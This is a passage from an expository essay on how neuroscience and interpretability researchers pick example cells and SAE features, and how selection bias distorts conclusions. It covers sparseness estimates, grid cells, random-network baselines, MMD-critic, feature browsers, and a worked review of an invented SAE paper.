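| 1 | 1% | 0.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 5 |
| 50 | 39% | 20 |
| 100 | 63% | 32 |

If five cells respond, the best guess is that each cell responds to about ten things, of which the researchers will usually have seen only one. A figure that shows a cell firing for one actress and not for 99 other pictures would be accurate, but the cell probably also responds to other things that the researchers didn't show.

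Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, applied this reasoning to 1,425 units from 34 sessions. They estimated sparseness, the share of all stimuli that a cell responds to, at 0.54% with a strict definition of a response and 1.2% with a looser one. If an adult recognizes between 10,000 and 30,000 objects, then at 0.54% each cell responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them. With about a billion neurons in the region, a typical picture would activate some 5 million. This fits Barlow's claim that a small proportion of cells are active at once, but it is far more than one cell per person.

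The estimate depends on several assumptions. The patients saw celebrities, landmarks and relatives, which may evoke more responses than less familiar things, and electrodes miss silent cells. Both would make the estimate too high, and Waydo and colleagues treat it as an upper limit. But some recorded cells may have nothing to do with recognizing objects, and including them would make the estimate too low. Leaving out half of the unresponsive cells raised it from 0.54% to 0.9%. The figure of 10,000 to 30,000 is probably the weakest. If the cells signal that something is familiar or recent, they may distinguish among only the few hundred things that the patient is keeping track of, and each cell may respond to just one or a few.

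The calculation also assumes that every cell has the same sparseness. With a sparseness of 0.54%, an average session should have had 15.9 responsive units, but the actual average was 7.9. The number of pictures that drove at least one unit was 16.4, close to the predicted 17.9. The responses were therefore concentrated in fewer cells than expected.

*Two-population model for MTL neurons* (Magyar and Collins, 2014) found the same problem in later recordings and fitted a model with two groups of cells. In the hippocampus, part of the medial temporal lobe, 7% of the cells responded to 2.6% of stimuli and the other 93% to only 0.1%. At those rates, showing 100 pictures to 1,000 cells would produce about 182 responses from the 70 busier cells and 93 from the other 930. Two-thirds of the responses would come from 7% of the cells, so published examples of responsive cells are an extremely biased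 sample.

A busier cell would respond to about 260 out of 10,000 things, and a typical cell to about ten. Typical cells are thus much closer to grandmother cells than the average suggests, though they still respond to more than one thing. The model fitted the hippocampus well but some nearby regions poorly, and real cells may vary continuously instead of forming two groups.

### Cells that respond to combinations

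Many cells have no simple description. In 2013, Rigotti and colleagues gave a reason why the brain might need such cells. They studied the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and decisions, and used the term "mixed selectivity" for cells that respond to combinations of variables. The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* stresses that the useful kind of mixed selectivity is nonlinear, meaning that a cell's response to a combination is not the sum of its responses to the parts.

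In a hypothetical task, a monkey must look left for a cat and right for a dog, but do the opposite when a light is on. One cell in its brain fires only for cats, and another fires only for the light. A third cell, which controls looking left, adds up the inputs from these two, with weights c and l, and fires if the total is above a threshold t. It must fire for a cat without the light (c > t) and for a dog with the light (l > t), but stay silent for a dog without the light (0 ≤ t) and for a cat with the light (c + l ≤ t). No weights meet all four conditions, because if c and l are each above t, and t is zero or more, their sum is also above t.

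One untidy cell solves the problem. If M is a cell that fires only for a cat with the light on, the right instruction is:

look left = cat + light − 2M

This equals 1 when the monkey should look left and 0 when it shouldn't. A researcher who tested M only with the light off would see no response and might leave M out of the paper.

Findings of mixed selectivity also need to be compared with a baseline, such as a randomly connected network. In *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, 99.9% of the 1,000 units in such a network showed mixed selectivity for the variables of a task. Even a small effect can be statistically significant, which was all the test required, so the result doesn't show that nearly all the units were strongly mixed. But it does make finding mixed cells in a brain weak evidence that learning produced them. *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a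 random network replicates pattern of selectivity* (Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2014) compared random wiring with recordings from monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order. Random connections explained only part of the mixed selectivity in the recordings, and a network rewired by a simple learning rule matched them more closely.

Cells that respond to one thing also occur alongside cells that respond to several. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same. Some prefrontal cells responded only to a number, some only to the decision, and others to combinations. If selectivity varies continuously, the cells that respond to one thing may be at one end of the range, and a figure that shows only those cells will make them look like a separate type.

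### Grid cells and their neighbors

Some of the brain's most easily described cells are in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus. When a rat explores a box, a grid cell fires at evenly spaced points across the floor, and a border cell fires along a wall. Diehl, Hon and colleagues (2017), in *Grid and Nongrid Cells in Medial Entorhinal Cortex Represent Spatial Location*, recorded 345 cells in seven rats without favoring any type.

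Only 17.7% of the cells were grid cells and 9.3% were border cells. Another 67.5% fired reliably in particular places but without a grid or border pattern. To count as spatial, a cell's firing had to carry more information about the rat's position than 95% of shuffled versions of its spikes, and its firing map had to be more consistent between the two halves of the session than in 95% of the shuffled versions. At most 5% of cells would pass by chance, so chance can't explain the result. Earlier studies had usually pooled the shuffled spikes of all cells, which ignores differences in firing rate, and would have classified many of these cells as non-spatial.

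Diehl and colleagues then changed the shape of the box or the color of its walls. The grid patterns shifted by only 1.3 cm for shape and 2.8 cm for color beyond the usual variation, while the maps of the untidy cells shifted by 13.1 and 15.3 cm. So the untidy cells carried information about the box that the position of the grid did not. Grid cells responded to the change by firing more at some points of the grid and less at others. Pictures of where grid cells fire would suggest that the region ignores the color of the walls, which is wrong even for grid cells.

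Hardcastle and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year, using a statistical model that did not require cells to fit predefined shapes. *Brain's Navigation Is More Complex Than Previously Thought* (2017), a summary in Neuroscience News, reports that the cells' firing patterns were very varied but informative, and that many cells combined several navigational variables. The number of cells of each type also depends on how the type is defined. *Coordinating Cognition*, a review of the entorhinal cortex, reports that researchers first estimated that about 15% of cells were tuned to running speed, while later estimates range from 30% to 80%.

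Grid cells can still be important. *Task-anchored grid cell firing is selectively associated with successful path integration-dependent behaviour* found that grid patterns sometimes align with positions in a task and sometimes keep their own spacing regardless. When the patterns aligned, animals did better at finding a reward by keeping track of their own movement, a skill called path integration. Alignment made no such difference when a cue marked the reward. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, likewise interpret grid cells as a precise code for path integration. Grid cells may therefore be a good example of how the brain does one particular job without being representative of the cells around them.

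### The population doctrine and the replies to it

Saxena and Cunningham (2019) and Ebitz and Hayden (2021) are standard references for the population doctrine, which treats a group of neurons as the basic unit of computation. If researchers record 100 neurons, they describe the activity at each moment as a point in a 100-dimensional space. They look for directions in that space along which activity varies with a quantity or a decision, even if no single neuron's activity does.

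Cao and colleagues (2025) contrast a model in which a few highly selective neurons each represent one person with a model in which every neuron responds to many faces that share features such as shape or skin tone. Recordings from a visual area in monkeys support a version of the shared-feature model, in which a neuron's firing rises steadily as faces change along some direction. Such a neuron fires most for the face furthest along that direction, and a figure that showed only that face would make the neuron look as if it represented one person.

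Populations of neurons also carry information in the region where researchers found the Aniston cell. For *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* (2019), Reber, Bausch and colleagues recorded 4,917 units in 25 patients who looked at ten pictures from each of ten categories. A classifier trained on the pattern of activity across units could identify the category of pictures that were not in its training data.

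Defenders of studying single cells reply that populations consist of cells. A direction in the space is a weighted sum of firing rates, so explaining how the brain produces it requires studying particular cells and their connections.

Analysts also choose how to summarize a population of neurons, and these summaries can mislead as badly as a chosen cell. A weighted sum of 99 or more neurons can usually split 100 pictures perfectly into any two groups, including groups picked by coin flips. With thousands of units, a perfect split would therefore not show by itself that the neurons encode the difference between the groups. The important evidence from Reber and colleagues is their test on new pictures, but even a fair test doesn't show that the rest of the brain uses the information.

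Causal experiments could settle such questions, and some support the usual interpretation of cells with simple responses. Hippocampal place cells fire when an animal is in a particular place. In 2015, de Lavilléon and colleagues gave sleeping mice rewarding brain stimulation whenever a chosen place cell fired, and after waking, the mice headed for that cell's place. In 2020, Robinson and colleagues stimulated place cells directly and changed how mice behaved in a virtual environment. Both results are good evidence that place cell firing means something to the animal. But neither experiment shows that a single cell is enough to produce these effects. Robinson's team stimulated groups of cells, and in the sleep experiment, other cells for the same place probably fired along with the chosen one.

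### Tidy cells in networks that never learned to navigate

The strongest recent challenge to cells with tidy responses comes from artificial networks. In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love (2024) took views of a virtual room from 289 positions, facing 24 directions at each. They fed these views to networks trained to recognize objects and to copies of those networks with random weights.

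Many units met the standard criteria for place cells, border cells or head-direction cells, which fire when an animal faces a certain way. Even the untrained networks contained such units, and a linear formula could estimate position, direction and distance to the nearest wall from their activations. Removing the units that scored highest as spatial cells harmed these estimates no more than removing random units did. Luo and colleagues concluded that spatial cell types arise in any sufficiently complex system and have no special role in spatial knowledge.

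The reviews published with *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition* raise several objections. Most of the spatial units in the networks were also tuned to direction, while many cells in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex are not. The brain's spatial cells still work in darkness, where a network that takes only images as input would have no information. The analysis did not cover grid cells. One reviewer also argued that researchers must do more than build a baseline and must show that real cells do no better than it. Luo and colleagues replied that they meant the networks only as a null hypothesis that researchers should have to rule out before claiming a new type of cell, not as a model of the brain. They planned further tests with blurred images and other rooms.

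The reviewers are right that the experiment can't show that the brain's spatial cells are superfluous. Luo and colleagues retrained the formula after each removal, so their removal test has the same weakness as the one on the sentiment neuron. But the null hypothesis is useful because, if an untrained image network contains place cells by the usual criteria, meeting those criteria is weak evidence that a cell exists for navigation.

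A cell with a random origin can still be useful. The 2025 preprint *Effective computations for hippocampal place cell phenomena in sparse untrained random networks* uses untrained networks to explain features of real place cells that are hard to explain if the cells learn about places through dedicated inputs. On that account, the resemblance between brains and random networks would be a clue to how place cells work.

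Even the label "spatial" is in dispute. *A memory model of rodent spatial navigation* proposes that each grid cell represents something non-spatial, such as a sound. Because laboratory boxes are so uniform, the sound would be present everywhere and the cell would fire all over the floor. This hypothesis still needs direct tests, but it points to a weakness in the evidence, since researchers can't discover that a cell responds to something they never vary.

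### Which arguments apply to artificial networks

The inference about the Aniston cell applies to artificial networks only if researchers know how many units they searched. In a search of 50 cells, finding one that responds to a particular person is surprising unless each cell responds to many things. But if each of 34 million features responded to exactly one of 10,000 things, each thing would have about 3,400 features, and a search for the Golden Gate Bridge would easily succeed. So researchers can't infer from finding that feature how many other things it responds to. They can measure this directly, at least for the kinds of input in their dataset, by running millions of inputs through the network, which nobody can do with a patient.

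Mixed selectivity resembles polysemanticity, but the two can have different causes. In superposition, unrelated features share a neuron. A cell that responds to a cat only when the light is on instead represents a combination that the animal needs, and splitting it into "cat" and "light" would lose that information. An SAE could in principle learn the combination as one feature, but someone who named the feature "cat" after looking at its top examples would miss that it also depends on the light.

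SAEs combine parts of both positions. Each feature is a direction across many neurons, in line with the population doctrine, but researchers describe features one at a time, as Barlow would have described cells. SAE training also has the two goals Barlow attributed to the sensory system, a complete representation and little activity. Recordings could contradict his hypothesis about the brain, but SAE training enforces low activity, so finding only a few active features on each token is no evidence that the network itself works that way.

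Arguments from biology mostly don't apply to artificial networks. Magyar and Collins cite calculations that the energy spikes use favors cells that respond to a few percent of stimuli, but an artificial neuron usually takes about the same computation whether it fires or not. Evidence about darkness and path integration concerns animals that move. Artificial networks do make the central question easier to test, because researchers can switch off any unit, or any direction across units, and measure the effect on every kind of input. They don't have to assume in advance that either single units or populations are the right level of description.

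## Choosing and reporting examples so that readers can judge them

Readers usually don't know how many units the authors looked at, why they kept the ones in the figure or what the rest were like, although most of this would fit in a long caption. Authors can write that caption only if they start keeping records before they find anything worth showing.

### Six steps for authors

| Step | Cost | What it can't fix |
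|---|---|---|
| State the claim and the group of units or inputs it covers | A sentence | A clear claim that is false |
| Fix the selection rule before looking | Less freedom to show surprises | A badly chosen rule |
| Record how many items you examined | Logging from the first day | Anything examined before the log began |
| Show random items beside the chosen ones | Space, and a less attractive figure | The uncertainty of a small sample |
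| Include failures | Half a page, and perhaps a reviewer's goodwill | A choice of mild failures |
| Publish the whole set | Storage and computing time | SAEs that the authors trained and never released |

How researchers should choose and test examples depends on what they claim. Those who claim that a feature for tide times exists need to test that feature thoroughly, while those who claim that features are typically clear need a random sample from a named group, such as all features of one SAE that fired on a given ten million tokens.

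Authors who fix a rule for choosing examples in advance can still explore one half of their text and then apply the rule to the other half. If the rule is to show the six features with the highest detection scores on the second half, the figure has to include all six, even if two are dull.

The record should state both how many features the researchers ranked and how many they read, because they often read only the top of a ranked list. Reading 200 features picked at random is very different from ranking 16,000 by score and reading the top 200.

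Even a short row of randomly chosen features is informative. If all six random features in a figure are clear, the 95% interval for the share of clear features is 61% to 100%, whereas six clear features picked by hand are compatible with almost any share. If only three of the six random features are clear, the interval is 19% to 81%. Because the interval can be this wide, the figure should supplement a larger rated sample.

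Authors should also use a rule to choose which failures to show. For example, they could show the first three units in the random sample that nobody could name. Reporting a failure rate can take even less work. Lindsey and colleagues reported in one sentence that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Prototypes and criticisms

Random inputs are good for estimating how often a label fits, but a handful of them can easily miss a common type of input. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016), in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, proposed a formal method, MMD-critic, for picking a few items that summarize a dataset. It first chooses prototypes, which together resemble the whole dataset, and then criticisms, which are items that the prototypes represent badly. The inputs on which a unit fires also form a dataset,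 so the method could be used to choose which of them to show.

The method measures how well the prototypes match the data by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σᵢⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Here the x's are the n items in the dataset, the z's are the m prototypes, and k is the similarity of two items, from 0 to 1. The first term is the average similarity within the dataset, which doesn't depend on the prototypes. The second term lowers the result when the prototypes are similar to much of the data, and the third raises it when they are similar to each other. If the prototypes have the same mix as the data, the result is zero.

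Suppose a unit fires on ten texts, six about bridges, three about towers and one about chess. For simplicity, let the similarity between two texts be 1 if they are on the same subject and 0 otherwise. MMD² is then the sum of squared differences between each subject's share of the data and its share of the prototypes.

| Three texts chosen as prototypes | MMD² |
|---|---|
| Three about bridges | 0.260 |
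| One on each subject | 0.127 |
| Two about bridges, one about towers | 0.016 |

If the bridge texts activate the unit most, showing its top three inputs would be the worst of these choices. The method would pick the last choice listed. It builds the set one item at a time, always adding the item that reduces MMD² most. Jitkrittum (2017) explains in slides on the paper that this achieves at least 63% of the best possible reduction if the similarity measure meets certain conditions.

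To find criticisms, the method calculates for each item x:

f(x) = average similarity of x to the dataset − average similarity of x to the prototypes

It selects criticisms for which f is far from zero, and an extra term favors criticisms that differ from one another. In the example, f is −0.07 for a bridge text (0.60 − 0.67), −0.03 for a tower text and 0.10 for the chess text, so the chess text is the criticism. A reader who sees it beside the three prototypes learns that "structures" is an incomplete description.

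Kim and colleagues tested the idea in a small pilot study. Participants saw examples from six groups of similar animals, such as types of fox, and then had to assign a new photograph to one of the groups.

| Examples of each group | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random images | 55% | 1.31 |
| All images | 56% | 1.86 |

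The study had only four participants (three, according to Kim and colleagues' own slides), and the standard deviations ranged from 20 to 41 points, so it can't show that criticisms help. One conference reviewer noted that participants might have done just as well with criticisms chosen at random, and another objected that the paper made no comparison with existing methods for finding outliers (NIPS, 2016). The low score for random images suggests that the best examples for teaching a concept may differ from the best examples for estimating a share, so a figure may need both.

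The result also depends on the number of prototypes and the similarity measure. With seven prototypes instead of three, the best choice in the example would include the chess text, which would then no longer be a criticism. Xplique's *MMDCritic*, a software guide, shows how to base the similarity measure on a network's internal activations, but the prototypes then reflect how the network groups inputs, which may not be how people would group them. Researchers who use the method should report both settings and apply it to a random sample of firings, because applying it to the top 20 inputs would summarize only those inputs.

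Showing a weight beside each example would make such figures easier to read. *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights* (2017) gives each prototype a weight. In the example, one bridge text with a weight of 0.6 and one tower text with a weight of 0.3 would represent everything except the chess text.

### Public feature browsers

Readers can also check a figure if they can look up the units that authors left out. OpenAI released an early tool for this, Microscope, in April 2020. According to InfoQ (2020), it showed feature visualizations, strongly activating images and responses to artificial images for the neurons of eight vision models. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a researcher who claims that one neuron detects cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector. Every neuron had its own link, so anyone could open all three and judge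 the claim. Generating such pictures can take hundreds of hours of GPU time, so a shared collection avoids a lot of repeated work.

Neuronpedia, the website for SAE features, has since done this for language models on a much larger scale. Visitors can search about 50 million features and other directions, jump to a random one, or type in text to see whether a feature fires. Neuronpedia's *Introduction* also lists 8.6 million neurons from ten models.

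Each Neuronpedia page includes some of the numbers that figures usually leave out. One page covers a feature that is active on 0.041% of tokens, which would be about 1,300 firings in the page's 24,576 passages of 128 tokens. The feature's automatic label is "technical descriptions of user interfaces and their functionalities", but the words whose probability it raises most include "typical", "example" and "sample". The label may be wrong, or the feature's effects may differ from what activates it. A reader can quickly see this mismatch on the page, but a figure with only the label and top inputs would have hidden it.

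Bricken and colleagues published a browser with every feature from 90 SAEs, including the 4,096 they studied most closely, which is the better view for judging the typical feature. They also published a view that starts from the text and shows every feature active on each token of 25 passages, which is better for judging the typical firing.

The order in which a browser lists features affects what casual visitors conclude. If it puts the highest-scoring features first, most visitors will see only those. A random order avoids this. Listing features by number usually works about as well, because SAE training starts from random weights, which makes the numbering arbitrary.

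Critics can cherry-pick from a feature browser too, because anyone who searches 50 million features for an obviously bad label will find one. The fair way to use a browser as a check is to decide how many random features to open, open them all and report the count.

### A checklist for automatic scores

If authors choose or defend their examples with autointerpretability scores, readers need to know how the authors calculated them. Van der Ben and colleagues propose a Minimum Reporting Checklist with five items:

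- **Corpus:** the name, size and subject matter of the text
- **Sampling:** how many activating examples the authors used per feature, and how they chose them
- **Draws:** how many independent sets of examples they drew, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation
- **Explainer:** the name and version of the model that wrote the descriptions
- **Stability:** at least one measure of whether scores or rankings hold up when the test is repeated

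Authors can supply the last item by running the Stability Check. They repeat the scoring several times and change only one thing between runs, preferably the random draw of examples, because redrawing them takes few resources and the draw often causes the most instability. They then calculate the intraclass correlation, which should be at least 0.5, and the overlap between the top features in different runs (the Jaccard index), which should be at least twice what chance would produce.

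The second threshold is very lenient. With 250 features, two random lists of ten would share 0.4 features on average, and an average overlap of about 0.8 would be enough to pass. A result could therefore pass even if a repeat would usually replace at least nine of the ten features. Van der Ben and colleagues describe passing as a minimum condition, not a guarantee. For a figure that shows top-scoring features, reporting the overlap itself would be better, for example that four of the six features were in the top ten in every run.

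The checklist is meant to make scores comparable between papers, so it leaves out much of what a reader of a figure needs. It has no item for how many features the authors examined or how they picked the ones they show. It also omits the model that judges the descriptions, although van der Ben and colleagues cite earlier work in which smaller judge models gave lower scores. Authors should report all three as well.

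### When an auditor can't detect cherry-picking

All these reports rely on authors to describe their procedure fully. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, January 2026) examines what an outsider can detect if the description is incomplete. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have to change for a model to make a different decision, such as "you would have got the loan if you earned €10,000 more". Many different changes usually work, so a lender can choose which one to mention.

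Their definition of cherry-picking starts from a fixed procedure, which consists of the models, the methods for generating explanations, and a rule for ranking the results. A provider cherry-picks if it reports any explanation that doesn't rank first under its own rule.

In one of their examples, a lender refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman who earns €25,000 in a temporary job. The model would have accepted her with two changes, if she were a man and earned €28,000, or with three, if she were 31 and earned €26,000 in a permanent job. If the lender's rule is to report the fewest changes, it must give the first explanation, which reveals that the model depends on gender.

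But the lender can look at both explanations and then announce a different rule. If the lender says it measures how far each item changes on a common scale, the second explanation is slightly closer (1.025 compared with 1.044) and is the correct one to report under that rule. Both rules are standard, so nothing looks wrong. Hinns and colleagues call this "omittance", because the provider leaves out the rule it really used.

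They then tested detection on Adult, a standard dataset of personal details. The simulated provider avoided explanations that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status.

An auditor with the code, model and random seeds could rerun the provider's procedure. When the provider claimed to report the closest explanation, the auditor could see that some of the reported explanations weren't the closest. When it claimed to report the one with the fewest changes, the auditor found no discrepancies in the first ten cases but eight in the first 100. An auditor who picked ten of those 100 cases at random would have about a 42% chance of missing all eight.

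Hinns and colleagues compared 100 restricted runs with 100 unrestricted runs that used the same seeds, averaging each run over the same 500 cases. In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so it looked better by this measure than the honest, unrestricted run. This can happen because the software stops at the first explanation that works, and ruling out some features can steer it away from pointless changes. Changing the seed often affected the averages more than cherry-picking by restriction did.

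Even an auditor who can reproduce every reported explanation learns only that the stated procedure could have produced it. The provider may have tried other seeds, settings or methods without disclosing them. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend fixing the procedure in advance, including the seeds, instead of looking for signs of cherry-picking afterwards. The tests cover one dataset and mostly one explanation method, so the rates may not apply elsewhere, but the argument about undisclosed attempts doesn't depend on them.

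An author can also cherry-pick a figure of randomly sampled units by trying many seeds. Suppose half of an SAE's features are clear. A random sample of six has a 1.6% chance of containing only clear features, but an author who tries 50 seeds has a 54% chance of getting at least one such sample. The author could then publish that seed and truthfully describe the six features as a random draw. Announcing the seed in a dated public record before the draw would prevent this, as would taking the seed from a number that nobody controls, such as the result of a future lottery.

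If the authors publish their SAE, anyone can draw a new random sample of 100 features. If only about half of the SAE's features are clear, the new sample should show this, even if the authors tried many seeds to find a better-looking sample. But resampling won't reveal whether the authors trained ten SAEs and released only the best one.

The definition also applies only partly here. Authors who promise the six highest-scoring features and show exactly those aren't cherry-picking by this definition, but their figure still doesn't show what most features are like. The rule they follow also has to suit the claim. A lender may also want to hide something, which most researchers don't. Fixing the rule in advance helps prevent honest mistakes too, because authors who want to see a pattern can drop awkward cases without noticing.

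Preregistration, which means publishing a research plan before collecting results, is the established form of this remedy. The evidence for its effects comes mainly from other fields. In the psychology comparison, for example, Registered Reports had far fewer positive results than ordinary papers. In interpretability, the October 2026 study that matched knowledge graphs through SAE features specified in advance which result would lead to a change in its account. This shows that such a commitment is practical, but one study can't show whether the practice would change what the field publishes.

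### A worked review

In an invented paper, the authors train an SAE with 16,384 features on a language model. They write that its features are "typically interpretable", and show six of them with the caption "Representative features learned by our SAE, with top-activating examples". A reviewer could ask:

1. Which features could have appeared in this figure?
2. How did you find these six, and how many others did you look at?
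3. How often does each label fit a random firing?
4. How often does each feature fire on new text that fits its label?
5. How many features in a random sample are clear to raters who don't know where they came from?
6. How many look clear in a network with shuffled weights?
7. Do the six recur in SAEs trained with other seeds?
8. What happens to the model's output when you switch them off?

The authors reply that 2,384 features never fired on their ten million tokens. They ranked the other 14,000 by detection score, read the top 200 and picked six that seemed clear and varied. They also collect the missing numbers:

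| Label | Top 20 inputs that fit | Random firings that fit (of 50) | New texts that activate it (of 50) | Other SAEs with a counterpart (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese text | 20 | 46 | 44 | 4 |
| Recipe quantities | 20 | 39 | 31 | 4 |
| Legal disclaimers | 20 | 33 | 35 | 3 |
| Apologies | 19 | 28 | 37 | 3 |
| Tide times | 20 | 41 | 12 | 0 |
| Sarcasm | 18 | 6 | 9 | 1 |

The six features look equally good from their top inputs, which were all the original figure showed, but the other columns reveal differences. The label "sarcasm" fits only the strongest activations of its feature, so the figure needs either a better label or a stated activation above which this one holds. The tide feature usually fires on text that fits its label, but it misses most such text and might not appear in an SAE trained with a different seed. It can stay as an example of what this SAE contains, but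 not as evidence of how the model represents tides.

To answer the fifth question, the researchers draw 100 of the 14,000 features at random, and two blind raters agree that 58 are clear. The 95% interval for the share of clear features is 48% to 67%. The data therefore don't establish that even half are clear, and the researchers have to drop the phrase "typically interpretable". If the true share is 58%, a new sample of 300 would have about an 80% chance of showing that it is above half.

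In a shuffled network, the raters find 31 of 100 features clear, but 27 of those respond to a single token. In the trained network, only 12 of the 58 clear features do. Excluding single-token features leaves 46 clear features in the trained network and 4 in the shuffled one, which is good evidence that training produced most of the more complex features.

The authors rewrite the caption:

> We chose these six features for clarity. We ranked the 14,000 features that fired at least once on ten million tokens of the Pile (another 2,384 never fired) by detection score, read the top 200 and picked six. Each row shows three of the feature's 20 strongest inputs and three random firings. The numbers show how many of 50 random firings fit the label, and how many of 50 new texts that fit the label activated the feature. These six are not typical. In a random sample of 100 of the 14,000 features, two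 blind raters agreed that 58 were clear (95% interval 48% to 67%). The next figure shows the first six features of that sample, including two that neither rater could name. All 16,384 features are online.

They haven't yet switched off any of the six features, so they also delete their sentence saying that the model "relies on" them.
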